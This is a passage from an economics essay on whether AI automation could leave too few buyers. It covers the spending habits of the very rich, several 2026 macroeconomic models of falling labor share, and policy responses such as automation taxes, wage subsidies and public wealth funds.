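A rise in share prices also affects demand differently from profit. A company earns a profit by selling something, and somebody has to spend that money again for the economy to keep selling as much as before. A rise in its share price doesn't mean anyone has produced anything new, so an owner who doesn't spend more in response leaves no goods unsold.

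Much of what economists count as saving by the rich is passive. Van Langenhove defines passive saving as capital gains and money from relatives, and active saving as income minus consumption. For the wealthiest tenth of Americans, rising asset values made up more than 80% of total saving. Their high saving rates therefore exaggerate how much of their income they leave unspent.

### What the Moody's figure measures

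Moody's estimates that the top 20% of earners account for about 59% of American consumer spending. This is compatible with the claim that the very rich spend little, because the top 20% are mostly well-paid workers and their families.

The 59% figure is for the third quarter of 2025. Beacon Economics quotes a post by Zandi that put the group's income threshold at $175,000 a year. Pringle reports that Moody's June 2026 update put the share at 60% and the threshold at about $200,000. Tens of millions of Americans live in such households, while the country has a little over 1,100 billionaires. If each billionaire spent $100 million a year, their spending would total about $110 billion, or about half a percent of American consumer spending.

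Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that Moody's infers each income group's spending by subtracting the group's estimated saving from its after-tax income. Moody's estimates the saving from Federal Reserve data on assets. If a group has $100 of after-tax income and saves $30, but Moody's estimates its saving at $20, Moody's will put the group's spending at $80 instead of $70.

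The economist Antoine Levy has argued that Moody's estimates of the top 10%'s share of spending are implausible. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), Levy pointed out that the top 10% of earners receive about 30% to 37% of income after taxes and government payments. Because they save more than other people, their share of spending should be lower than that. Moody's put it at 49.2% in mid-2025. After Moody's began to account for taxes, its estimate for the year was 45.8%. Levy's limit isn't strict, because rich people can also pay for things by selling assets or borrowing against them. But they would have to do a lot of this for their share of spending to reach 45.8%.

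The main official survey gives a much lower share of spending for the top 10%, 22.9% in 2024. It also has problems, because people with very high incomes are reluctant to answer and others forget some of what they bought. Horwich says it now captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts.

| Estimate | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 20% | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
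| Moody's | About 46% | About 59% | Up from about 50% for the top 20% in the late 1990s |
| Hoham and Yang, with Moody's method and taxes | – | 57% | Up from 53% in the 1990s |
| Official survey | 23% | About 38% | Almost none |
| Official survey combined with national accounts | 26% | – | Almost none since 2000 |

Zandi has said he is less sure of the level than of the long rise. Economists disagree about the rise as well, as the table shows. Data on recent purchases don't settle the disagreement. Liberty Street Economics' *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026) finds that households earning more than $125,000 have driven the growth of retail spending since 2023. But Horwich, using the same New York Fed data, finds that spending has grown 36% since 2020 among the highest-earning third and 29% among the lowest-earning third. Moody's estimates that the top 10% increased their spending by 62%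 over about the same period.

None of these sources separates out the very rich. They also sort people by income, while the largest fortunes consist of shares that may pay little income in a given year. A billionaire who borrows against shares to pay for an expensive life could appear in the data to have a modest income. Without good data on spending by wealth, the top 20% figure can't show whether billionaires would replace the spending of workers who lost their wages.

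### Why people leave money unspent

One explanation for low spending is satiation. Imas gives the example of artificial light, which he takes from the economist Luis Garicano. A household in 1800 had to spend a day's wage to light its home. By the 1990s, light cost only a 40,000th as much after adjusting for inflation, but people didn't use 40,000 times more of it, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

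The example is weaker evidence of satiation than it looks. If people used 1,000 times as much light as before, their spending on it would still fall to a fortieth of what it was. Spending on light shrinks whenever use grows more slowly than the price falls, whether or not people have all the light they want. People also spent the savings on other things. Satiation would limit a person's total spending only if it applied to everything money can buy, including things not yet invented, which Imas considers a big assumption.

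Another possibility is that rich people value wealth for itself. The economists Mian, Straub and Sufi described this with a utility function, a formula for how satisfied a person is with different choices. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use it in this form for owners of capital:

lifetime satisfaction = sum over all years t of β^t × [log c_t + φ/(1 − ξ) × a_t^(1 − ξ)]

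Here c is what the person consumes in a year and a is the wealth the person still has at the end of it. The parts work as follows:

- β is slightly below 1, so later years count for less than earlier ones.
- log c is the satisfaction from consumption. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from $50 million to $100 million a year is worth no more than going from $50,000 to $100,000.
- The last term is the satisfaction from holding wealth, apart from anything the wealth might later buy. A higher φ makes wealth matter more compared with consumption.
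- ξ is between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly additional wealth loses its appeal. Because it is below 1, wealth loses its appeal more slowly than consumption does, and people save a growing part of their money as they get richer.

A simplified example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a person thinks only about this year's consumption and the wealth left at the end of it. The person will keep spending until one more dollar of consumption is worth the same as one more dollar of wealth:

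1/c = φ/a^ξ, so c = a^ξ/φ

If ξ is 0.5, someone with 100 times as much wealth spends only 10 times as much. With φ set so that a person with $1 million spends $50,000 a year, the formula gives:

| Wealth | Spending per year | Spending as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | 5% |
| $100 million | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | $5 million | 0.05% |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | 0.005% |

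The value of ξ is only an illustration, and some real billionaires certainly spend more than this. Unlike satiation, the formula has no ceiling on spending. It just rises much more slowly than wealth. (If ξ were 0, spending would be the same at every level of wealth.)

Fornaro and Wolf say that functions of this type describe the saving of the richest 1% of Americans well. This helps predict how much the rich will save but doesn't show why they save, because people with other motives could fit the same formula.

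One such reason is control, since a founder who sells shares to pay for a yacht usually gives up votes in the company. Another is the wish to leave a fortune to descendants or a cause. About half of what people leave behind is money they saved in case they lived a long time. That motive can't explain why someone would keep $100 billion, so a deliberate legacy is probably more important among the very rich.

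These motives would lead to different behavior if circumstances changed. A satiated owner would spend more if someone invented a product worth buying. A founder who cares about control would spend more if they could do so without losing votes, for example by borrowing against the shares. People who want their descendants to be rich might spend little themselves, but their heirs might spend the money later. Trusts can prevent that, and Trammell notes that older laws in much of the West made it even easier to stop heirs from selling the family estate.

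### What a trillion dollars could buy

At a return of 5%, a fortune of $1 trillion brings in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. Elon Musk's fortune was already close to $1 trillion in November 2026. Someone with this income could earn back the price of a $500 million yacht in less than four days. The full annual income could employ half a million personal staff at $100,000 each.

Ordinary luxuries therefore can't absorb such an income, mainly because one person has limited time to enjoy them. But there are several other ways to spend money.

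New products are the most familiar source of new spending. Imas mentions air conditioning, foreign travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as things earlier generations didn't know they would want, and suggests that AI could add personal companions, virtual worlds and treatments to extend life. Life extension could be especially expensive, since someone who has everything else might pay almost any price for more years. It would also give people a reason to save more, because their money would have to last longer.

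Computing power might be the best example of something a person could keep buying. It doesn't take up the owner's time the way a yacht does. If a powerful AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent, $137 million would rent about 1.9 million of them for a day, and those chips could run an enormous number of AI agents working on whatever interests the owner. Space projects and gifts could also absorb almost any amount of money.

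Some goods are valuable because other people can't have them. Trammell imagines people with quadrillions of dollars bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. They could pay any amount for it, because each wants to outbid the others.

But a purchase like that creates little demand for output. If rivals push the price of a beach from $1 billion to $100 billion, nobody makes anything new. The seller receives the $100 billion and then decides what to do with it. Competition for status creates demand for output only when people compete by buying things that others have to make, such as ever larger yachts.

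Much of the other spending counts as investment instead of consumption. The difference matters because consumption uses up part of a fortune, while a successful investment makes it larger:

| What the owner pays for | How national accounts treat it | What the owner has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A new yacht | Consumption | A yacht that loses value |
| Medical treatment to live longer | Consumption | Better health |
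| Computing for personal use | Consumption | Whatever the AI made or found out |
| An existing beach or painting | Neither, apart from fees | An asset that may gain value |
| A company's data center, rocket or medical research | Investment | A claim on future profits |
| A gift to a person or charity | Neither, until the recipient spends it | No money, but perhaps influence |

The same activity can belong in different rows. A trip into orbit for pleasure is consumption, but building rockets to sell such trips is investment. An owner's AI agents might make films for the owner to watch, or design a drug for the owner's company to sell. The most ambitious projects of the very rich, such as AI laboratories and space companies, are mostly investment. These projects can use unlimited amounts of money, but they don't show that the very rich want unlimited consumption.

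Giving works differently because the money goes to people who may spend more of it. The giver determines how much reaches them and how soon. Poor families would spend a cash payment quickly, whereas a foundation can hold most of its money for decades.

### What happens to the income they don't spend

Low spending does limit inequality in consumption. Suppose the trillionaire spends $1 billion a year, and a typical household earns and spends $80,000. The trillionaire's income is 625,000 times the household's, but their consumption is only 12,500 times as large.

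The household doesn't necessarily get to consume what the trillionaire doesn't. Part of the unspent income may pay for data centers or factories, which could make everyone richer later but don't give anyone more to consume now. Part of it may be lent to other people. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2021), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, found that the saving of the richest 1% of Americans had risen greatly over 40 years, but that it was accompanied by more borrowing by other households and the government instead of more investment. The borrowers could consume more than they earned for a while, and the rich ended up owning their debts. Sufi told Chicago Booth that people are angry about how much the rich consume, but "that's better than what they're actually doing", because money spent on a yacht at least pays the people who build it.

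Unspent income also makes the next year's income larger. Take two people who each start with $1 trillion and earn 5% a year. One spends 2% of that income and the other spends half:

| After 50 years | Spends 2% of income | Spends 50% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $10.9 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Spending per year | $11 billion | $86 billion |

The frugal owner consumes about an eighth as much as the other but is three times as rich. Measuring inequality by consumption would make the frugal owner look like the smaller problem, even though that owner could buy far more companies and newspapers and fund far more political campaigns.

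The largest real fortunes have grown quickly too. Saez and Zucman (2026), in an analysis of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed wealth tax, calculate that the average wealth of roughly the 400 richest Americans grew 6.5% a year after inflation between 1982 and 2025. Average family income grew 1.2% a year. The fortunes multiplied about 15-fold over that period, while family income rose by about two-thirds. Most of the 400 richest in 2025 were not among the 400 richest in 1982, so this overstates how fast a typical fortune grew. But the largest fortunes could not have grown this much if their owners had spent most of their returns.

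The low spending of the very rich is therefore a poor reason to think they can't capture the gains from AI. It limits their consumption, and it could limit their profits if businesses as a whole ran short of customers, but it makes their share of wealth rise faster as long as the economy keeps growing.

### Forcing the rich to spend

Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rule for individuals as one way to stop this, similar to the requirement that American foundations already face. The rule could set an annual minimum, or it could cap inheritances so that people had to spend their money within their lifetimes. If the government took whatever someone failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

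In the earlier example of how ownership narrows, the rich group earned 10% a year on its wealth, while everyone else's wealth grew 4.2% a year. To slow the rich group's growth to 4.2%, the rule would have to make members spend 5.8% of their wealth each year. Someone with $1 trillion would have to spend $58 billion a year, or about $159 million a day.

The hard part would be deciding what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel point out that people might spend on things close to investment, such as research and development. An owner could pay for a private laboratory, report the cost as spending and keep the discoveries. Buying a famous beach would satisfy a loosely written version of the rule without making the owner any poorer.

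A strict version of the rule that counted only consumption would push people to use up labor, energy and materials on things they barely wanted. It would narrow the gap in wealth by widening the gap in consumption. Counting gifts as spending could avoid this waste, but the rule would then have to exclude gifts to family trusts and to foundations that the giver controls.

Trammell and Patel call the rule somewhat ham-fisted, but they like that it is simple and that politicians wouldn't have to describe it as a tax. A $58 billion tax would slow the fortune's growth just as much, and the government could give the money to people who needed it.

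## Whether lost wages would leave too few buyers

Martin Ford predicted in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that an economy built on mass production would decline once automation took most jobs, because people who depend on wages are "the same individuals who buy the products produced" (quoted in Imas). Jaron Lanier made a similar argument in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), as did Reich, a former US labor secretary, in a July 2026 column, *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* Companies struck about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of 2026, but Reich finds that people in the industry have no answer when asked who will buy the results. He doubts that shorter working weeks would help, because a company that cuts the week from five days to four will probably pay for only four days.

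Workers who lose wages have less to spend, but the money their employer saves goes to its owners, to the suppliers of its machines or, through lower prices, to its customers. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say used similar reasoning in 1803 to argue that production creates its own demand. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Kotlikoff gives the example of a shoemaker who can swap shoes for pizza. But a shoemaker who sells shoes for money can save the money instead of buying pizza, and the pizza maker then loses a customer. Three models from 2026 describe what might happen when income moves to people who save more of it.

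### How output could fall by half

In the island parable, machines could make 10,000 units a day but the owners wanted only 200. Imas's formal model allows for less extreme cases:

output = baseline consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is what people buy regardless of their income. The average marginal propensity to consume is the share of each extra dollar of income that workers and owners spend, averaged across the two groups and weighted by each group's share of total income.

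Imas starts with an economy that produces 100 units. Workers receive 60 and spend 90% of that, or 54. Owners receive 40 and spend 20%, or 8. Baseline consumption is 38, so total spending is 100 and companies sell everything they make.

Then AI cuts the labor share to 5% and prices by 30%. Baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The average marginal propensity to consume falls from 0.62 to 0.235:

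0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235

If companies kept producing 100 units, people would buy only 63.5 of them. Companies would cut production to 63.5, but incomes would then fall too, and people would buy only about 55. Each further cut would be smaller, and output would settle at 40/0.765, or about 52.

Owners could prevent the fall by spending more. Baseline consumption accounts for 40 units and workers' spending from wages for 4.5, so owners would have to buy the other 55.5 to keep output at 100. With an income of 95, they would be spending about 58 cents of each dollar instead of 20.

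Most growth forecasts leave this problem out. Imas points to a rule called Hulten's theorem, which estimates the gain from a cheaper input by that input's share of total costs. If labor in one industry accounts for 10% of GDP and AI makes it free, the rule predicts that GDP will rise by about 10%. This prediction assumes that the economy sells whatever it can produce.

Imas nevertheless expects weak demand to slow growth but probably not to reduce output. People would keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence or trust, and laws would require human judgment in some jobs, so the labor share would fall more slowly and not as far. Owners might find new things to buy, and companies might invest in making them. Governments would probably expand social insurance or share out capital before output shrank.

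The point about a slower fall is weaker than it looks, at least with the example's numbers. Baseline consumption rises by only 2 units, so output drops below 100 once the labor share falls below 57%. Baseline consumption would have to double to about 76 to keep output at 100 with a labor share of 5%. The reassurance therefore depends mostly on people buying much more as prices fall, or on investment and government policy, which the formula leaves out.

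It is also unclear who pays for the baseline consumption. After the collapse, it makes up 40 of the 52 units people buy, while workers' wages total less than 3. Workers could pay for their part with savings, loans or government benefits, but savings and loans would run out. If baseline consumption fell to 20, output would fall to about 26.

### When the young save too little

*Robots Are Us*, a paper by Kotlikoff, Benzell and others, describes a different way that automation could shrink the economy. In its model, young people write software or provide personal services, save part of their wages and live on the savings when they are old. When software starts to last longer, programmers earn more at first. Later they compete with the software that earlier programmers left behind, and wages fall. The young then save less, while the old spend what they have, so the economy ends up with fewer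 machines and buildings.

In one simulation that Imas reports, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The stock of physical capital shrinks by 65%. If people save much more of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

Kotlikoff describes this as weak demand limiting supply, but the problem is nearly the opposite of the one Ford worried about. The economy in *Robots Are Us* runs short of savings to pay for new capital, while companies on Imas's island run short of customers. Owners who save most of their income would ease a shortage of savings but worsen a shortage of customers.

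### Why companies might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how companies might each lay people off even if they all knew that layoffs would hurt sales.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the same job for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income from another job or from benefits, and loses the other $70. Workers spend half of their income on the products of their own industry. Each replaced worker therefore costs the industry $35 a day in sales:

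lost sales = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35

If the industry has ten identical companies selling the same product at the same price, each gets a tenth of total sales. The company that replaces the worker saves $70 and loses $3.50 of sales, while its nine rivals together lose the other $31.50. With N companies, each one bears 1/N of the loss in sales it causes, so a monopoly would bear all of it.

In the model, jobs also get harder to automate as a company goes on. Suppose each company has 100 jobs, and the extra daily cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. A company acting alone automates until

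$70 − $35/N = extra cost of the next job

Companies that wanted to maximize their joint profits would count the whole loss and stop automating when the extra cost reached $35 ($70 − $35), which happens at 35 jobs each. Ten companies acting separately would each automate about 66 jobs. With a very large number of companies, each would automate 70, twice as many as would be best for them as a group.

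The table shows what each company gains and loses per day when there are very many of them:

| Jobs that every company automates | 0 | 35 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from replacing workers | $0 | $2,450 | $4,900 |
| Cost of fitting AI into the business | $0 | $613 | $2,450 |
| Lost sales | $0 | $1,225 | $2,450 |
| Change in profit | $0 | +$612 | $0 |
| Income of the company's original workers | $10,000 | $7,550 | $5,100 |

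When every company automates 70 jobs, none of them is more profitable than before, and the workers have lost almost half their income. But a company that stopped at 35 while its rivals automated 70 would do even worse. It would lose $2,450 of sales because of the others' layoffs and gain only $1,837 from its own automation. Companies would therefore break an agreement to automate less unless someone could enforce it.

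In the model, better AI makes the problem worse. If AI also produces more than the worker did, each company hopes to take customers from the others by automating faster, but they all do the same, so none gains customers.

The factor of two depends heavily on workers spending half of their income on their own industry's products. Call center workers spend far less than half their wages on call centers. If they spent 2%, each layoff would cost the industry only $1.40 in sales, and the companies would do best as a group by cutting about 69 jobs, almost the same as the 70 they would cut if they chose separately. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas correctly argue that looking at one industry understates the damage, because layoffs also reduce sales in other industries. But the model also ignores the money that companies pay for AI, which becomes income and spending elsewhere.

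Output doesn't fall in this model either. AI does each job exactly as well as the worker did, and the price drops until customers buy all the output. Wages and profits fall, but anyone whose income is unaffected can buy the same goods for less.

### What changes when owners spend their profits

The basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Suppose instead that they spend half of their profits on those products, and that fitting AI into the business costs nothing. Replacing a worker still removes $35 of workers' spending, but it adds $70 to profits. The owners spend $35 of that, so total sales don't fall.

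The share of profits that owners must spend to break even is the lost sales divided by the saving. Here that is $35/$70, or 50 cents per dollar, which is close to the 58 cents in Imas's example. Estimates of how much owners spend range from about a sixth of profits to all of them, so it is unclear whether owners would spend enough. If AI cost $80 a day instead of $30, replacing a worker would save only $20 but still remove $35 of spending, so owners could not make up the loss even if they spent the entire saving.

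When fitting AI into the business is costly, owners' spending does little to stop companies from automating too much. With ten companies and owners who spend half their profits, each company automates about 63 jobs, compared with 66 if the owners spent nothing. The best number for the companies as a group is still 35 each, because the owners' spending raises total profits in the same proportion however many jobs the companies automate.

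### How a central bank could turn a slump into a boom

Fornaro and Wolf add a central bank. Machines in their model do a share of the economy's tasks, and capital receives the same share of income. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save much of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. In the numerical example, AI raises the capital share from 40% to 43% over a few years. At full employment, output would eventually be 10% higher.

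Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) unchanged. As in the 100-unit economy, capital income must equal owners' consumption plus investment. At an unchanged interest rate, both depend only on capital income, so capital income stays at 40. Since 40 is now 43% of output, output falls to 40/0.43, or about 93.

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom:

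| Long-run result | Before automation | Interest rate unchanged | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Labor share | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Capital income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

Imas's formula gives a similar slump for the same fall in the labor share. With baseline consumption unchanged at 38, output drops to about 95. The two models differ mainly in what might offset the fall.

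The boom begins with investment, because companies have to build the machines before they use them. Workers' consumption falls at first and rises above its old level only after the extra machines have made the economy more productive. The investment also pushes up the interest rate needed to prevent overheating, so the central bank has to raise rates before it can lower them.

Keeping everyone employed also causes inflation early on. In the first year of the example, the labor share falls from 60% to 58.5%. If output per worker hasn't risen yet, the real wage at which companies will employ everyone is 2.5% lower. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise by about 2.5% instead. Kevin Warsh, then a possible future chair of the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would hold prices down by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf agree that higher productivity does this, but in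 their example it comes too late to prevent the early inflation. A central bank that allowed no inflation would have to keep interest rates high and accept unemployment.

Later the central bank may have the opposite problem, too little demand. Once companies have built the machines, investment slows, and workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption. This lowers the natural interest rate, the rate at which people would buy everything the economy can produce at full employment. In the example, safe bonds initially pay only 0.5% after inflation, so the central bank has little room to cut. If the natural rate drops below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate enough to match. Unemployment then rises, companies invest less because they expect weak sales, and the economy loses some of its capacity to produce.

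The example probably overstates how easily an economy could fall into this trap. It assumes the real interest rate cannot go below zero, but a central bank that cuts its rate to zero when people expect 2% inflation gets a real rate of −2%. Fornaro and Wolf also leave out faster growth from AI-driven discoveries, which could encourage companies to invest and owners to spend. They say they are not predicting a slump, and they call their numbers highly speculative.

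### Why the models reach different results

The three models make different assumptions about what happens to the money that workers no longer receive:

| | Imas | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Fornaro and Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| What workers spend | 90% of extra income | 50% of income, on their own industry's products | All of their income |
| What owners spend | 20% of extra income | Nothing in the basic version | Little of their extra wealth |
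| Investment | None in the basic version | None beyond fitting AI into the business | Depends on expected sales and interest rates |
| What falls when workers spend less | Output | Prices and profits | Output, unless the central bank prevents it |
| Remedy | A public wealth fund | An automation tax | Employment subsidies and lower interest rates |

Imas gets the largest collapse in demand because the labor share nearly disappears and owners' savings don't fund any spending or investment. Fornaro and Wolf consider a fall in the labor share of only three percentage points, and they allow lower interest rates to encourage both. That makes their model the most useful guide to the next few years, though it can't show whether a central bank could sustain demand if the labor share fell to 5%.

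### An automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose. In the example with ten companies, the tax is $31.50 a day. For each job it automates, a company then saves $70, pays $31.50 in tax and loses $3.50 of its own sales, which leaves $35. It automates 35 jobs, which is the best number for the group.

The government could use the revenue to retrain workers, and the tax would fall as retraining succeeded. If workers recovered 60% of their lost income instead of 30%, each layoff would cost the industry $20 in sales and the right tax would be $18.

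In this model, an ordinary tax on profits doesn't change how many jobs a company automates, because a company that keeps 60% of its profit still makes the most profitable choice. A basic income doesn't change that choice either, because the company's customers receive the same payment whether or not the company automates. Both policies could still help with the problem in Imas's model by moving money to people who spend it.

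*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason to tax automation. Employers pay payroll taxes on workers but not on AI, so replacing workers lowers a company's tax bill and reduces funding for the retirement and health programs those workers may need. American employers generally pay 7.65% of wages up to a limit, or about $8 on a $100 wage. A tax on companies' use of AI could remove this advantage, though $8 is far below the $31.50 in the example.

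Deciding what to tax would be hard. A new company that uses AI from the start has never laid anyone off, so nobody can count how many jobs it has automated. A tax on all business use of AI would be easier to collect, but it would fall on a doctor who uses AI to see more patients. One country's tax could push automation abroad. The tax would also give up benefits if AI makes goods cheaper or better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates those benefits.

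### Employment subsidies

Fornaro and Wolf would pay employers part of their wage bill, or cut taxes on labor, which has the same effect. In their model

labor share = share of tasks that workers do / (1 − subsidy rate)

After automation, workers do 57% of tasks. A 5% wage subsidy brings their share of income back to 60% (0.57/0.95). It costs 3% of output, which owners pay through a tax. Workers have more to spend, and companies don't need to raise prices as much because hiring costs less. The subsidy helps most in a slump, when stronger sales also encourage investment. At full employment, workers' extra consumption leaves less output for building machines.

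The subsidy works much less well if automation goes further. If labor's share of income were 5%, restoring the old split would take a subsidy of about 92%. Companies would then have good reason to keep people in jobs that machines could do better, but Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to affect automation.

A subsidy could also replace the automation tax. In the example with very many companies, paying a company $35 a day for each worker it keeps would discourage automation as much as charging it $35 for each job it automates. But the subsidy would cost the government $2,275 a day per company, while the tax would raise $1,225.

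### A public wealth fund

Imas prefers to give everyone a share of the capital. A government fund would own shares in companies and pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil revenue. People could not sell their stakes, because otherwise some would sell them in an emergency or lose them to a scam, and then have neither wages nor dividends.

The fund would have to be very large to prevent a collapse like the one in Imas's example. Suppose its dividends go to people who spend 90% of them. To keep output at 100 with a labor share of 5%, the fund would have to own about 55% of all capital. Reich proposes a fund that owns half of all AI shares. Even a fund that owned half of all capital would keep output at about 92 if it paid out all its earnings, and at about 62 if it reinvested half of them.

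Imas argues that a fund, unlike a tax on AI companies, wouldn't discourage investment, but that depends on how the government gets the shares. It could buy them with borrowed money or taxes on something else, but buying half of all capital would be very expensive. Forcing companies to hand over half of their shares would be cheaper for the government, but investors who expected this to happen again would be less willing to pay for new machines. Buying gradually, before AI profits become very large, would avoid some of the cost.

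A fund can also address concerns about both too little spending and too little saving. Its dividends support spending now, and its reinvested earnings pay for new capital, although the same dollar can't do both. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, giving workers a share of profits reduces excessive automation but doesn't end it, because workers spend only part of that money on the industry's products.

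### What growth of 4.3% tests

The American economy currently has enough buyers. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, or about 1.1% over the quarter. Spending by American consumers and private investors together grew faster, at an annual rate of 5.8%, while the labor share was at a record low.

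So a falling labor share does not automatically make an economy shrink. Investment in AI explains part of the growth. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% and spending on information processing equipment at 37.4%. Consumer spending also rose, by 3.8%.

The current US economy partly resembles the early boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model, which has heavy investment, inflation and falling real wages. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose about 3.7%, according to Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to Global News (2026), *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists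 still expect rate hike*, so the zero lower bound does not constrain policy now.

But there are other explanations for these figures. Fighting with Iran has raised energy prices, and the labor force has shrunk by a million people in a year. In *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, recent job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Consumer spending also grew strongly in the third quarter, whereas total consumption falls at the start of the boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe.

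Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a more specific test of whether profits fall while companies are laying off large numbers of workers. BEA reports that corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third. That counts against their trap operating across the whole economy today. It could still exist in industries with many small competitors, such as customer support, because large profits elsewhere would hide those industries' falling profits in the total.

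The 4.3% growth figure is weak evidence of what would happen if AI did most work. At the spending rates in Imas's example, a one-point fall in the labor share initially removes only 0.7 units of spending from an economy of 100, which an investment boom can easily replace. A fall in the share to 5% would remove 38.5 units. The growth figure is also provisional, and a third estimate is due on December 23, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

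Consumer spending may already be weakening. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that inflation-adjusted spending stalled in October even though incomes rose, and that households saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September. One month is too short to establish a trend. Weak consumer spending will matter more when companies slow their spending on data centers, because consumers will then have to buy more of what the economy produces while a record-low share of income goes to wages.

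## Whether investment can replace consumer spending

If owners invest the income they don't spend on themselves in chips, power plants, robots and research, companies can sell everything they make even while most people buy little. This is the main reply to the worry about a shortage of customers. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (Ralph Mao, July 2025) takes it furthest, arguing that companies run by AI might one day trade mainly with each other, in an economy much larger than the consumer market.

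### How much investment it would take

Imas adds investment to the model in which output fell by half. Before AI, the economy produces 100 units a year, of which companies invest 15, and companies own machines and buildings worth 300 units. If the labor share then falls from 60% to 5%, companies would have to invest more than 50 units a year to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Without them, output falls to about 37.

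The arithmetic is short. Consumers at first buy 85 units. Of these, 62 depend on their income and 23 do not. After automation people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, so at an output of 100 they would buy 46.5 units and leave 53.5 for investment. If companies instead go on investing 15% of whatever they produce,

output = 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

In the version of the model without investment, output fell only to 52. Including investment makes the slump deeper because companies that sell less also invest less, and the capital stock eventually shrinks in the same proportion as output.

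No large economy has sustained an investment share of 53.5%. China has come closest, investing more than 40% of its GDP for about two decades and peaking at about 47% around 2011. Singapore invested a similar share in the early 1980s. The United States invests a little over a fifth of its GDP. Much of China's investment went into apartments, roads and railways. China also sold part of its output abroad, which the world as a whole can't do.

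A smaller fall in the labor share would require less investment. If capital's share rose to 70%, for example, investment would need to be about 36% of output at the same spending rates, a level China has exceeded for years.

Investment-led booms have tended to end, though. Ralph Mao cites the United States, the Soviet Union and China as examples. One reason is that machines needed workers. Suppose capital earns a third of income and grows by 10% a year, while the workforce and technology stay the same. After ten years there is 2.6 times as much capital but only 37% more output. Each machine then adds about half as much as it did at the start, so companies have much less reason to buy another.

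### Machines that build machines

If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, returns would not have to fall like this. In the 100-unit economy after automation, wages are 10, total consumption is 55 and investment is 45. Suppose this economy has 300 units of capital and 5% of it wears out each year. Then 15 units of investment replace old machines, and the other 30 add 10% to the capital stock. If output rises in proportion to capital, the economy grows 10% a year.

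Total consumption drops from 80 to 55 in the first year, but growth brings it back to 80 after about four years. If wages stay at a tenth of output, they take about 19 years to return to 60. So an economy can grow quickly for a long time without mass consumption, even while most people are much poorer than before.

Trade between companies can't replace consumer spending by itself, because somebody still has to want the final product. If an AI company sells $10 of computing to a manufacturer, which uses it to make a $50 machine, the economy has produced $50 of final output, not $60.

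Mao argues that investment stops when it no longer earns a return, and that returns used to depend on people because people carried the gains from one industry into others. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive by letting people get around. AI that invents things and puts them to use could carry those gains instead. That is plausible if AI can do all of this, but it doesn't explain what the return is for, since an owner who turns 100 machines into 110 is better off only if the extra ten are eventually useful.

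Whether an investment is worthwhile depends on what the owner wants. The owners in the island parable wanted nothing more, so they had no reason to build another net. An owner has a reason to invest if he plans to spend the money in 30 years, wants to colonize Mars, or simply likes being rich. Investment therefore requires people who have a use for its results, but they can be few and patient.

The owners' patience also has to influence the managers who order the machines, who mostly look at expected sales. It does so through interest rates. When owners want to save more than companies want to borrow, rates fall, and projects that pay off slowly become worthwhile. A power line that earns $1 a year forever is worth $20 at an interest rate of 5% and $50 at 2%. This stops working if rates can't fall far enough, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

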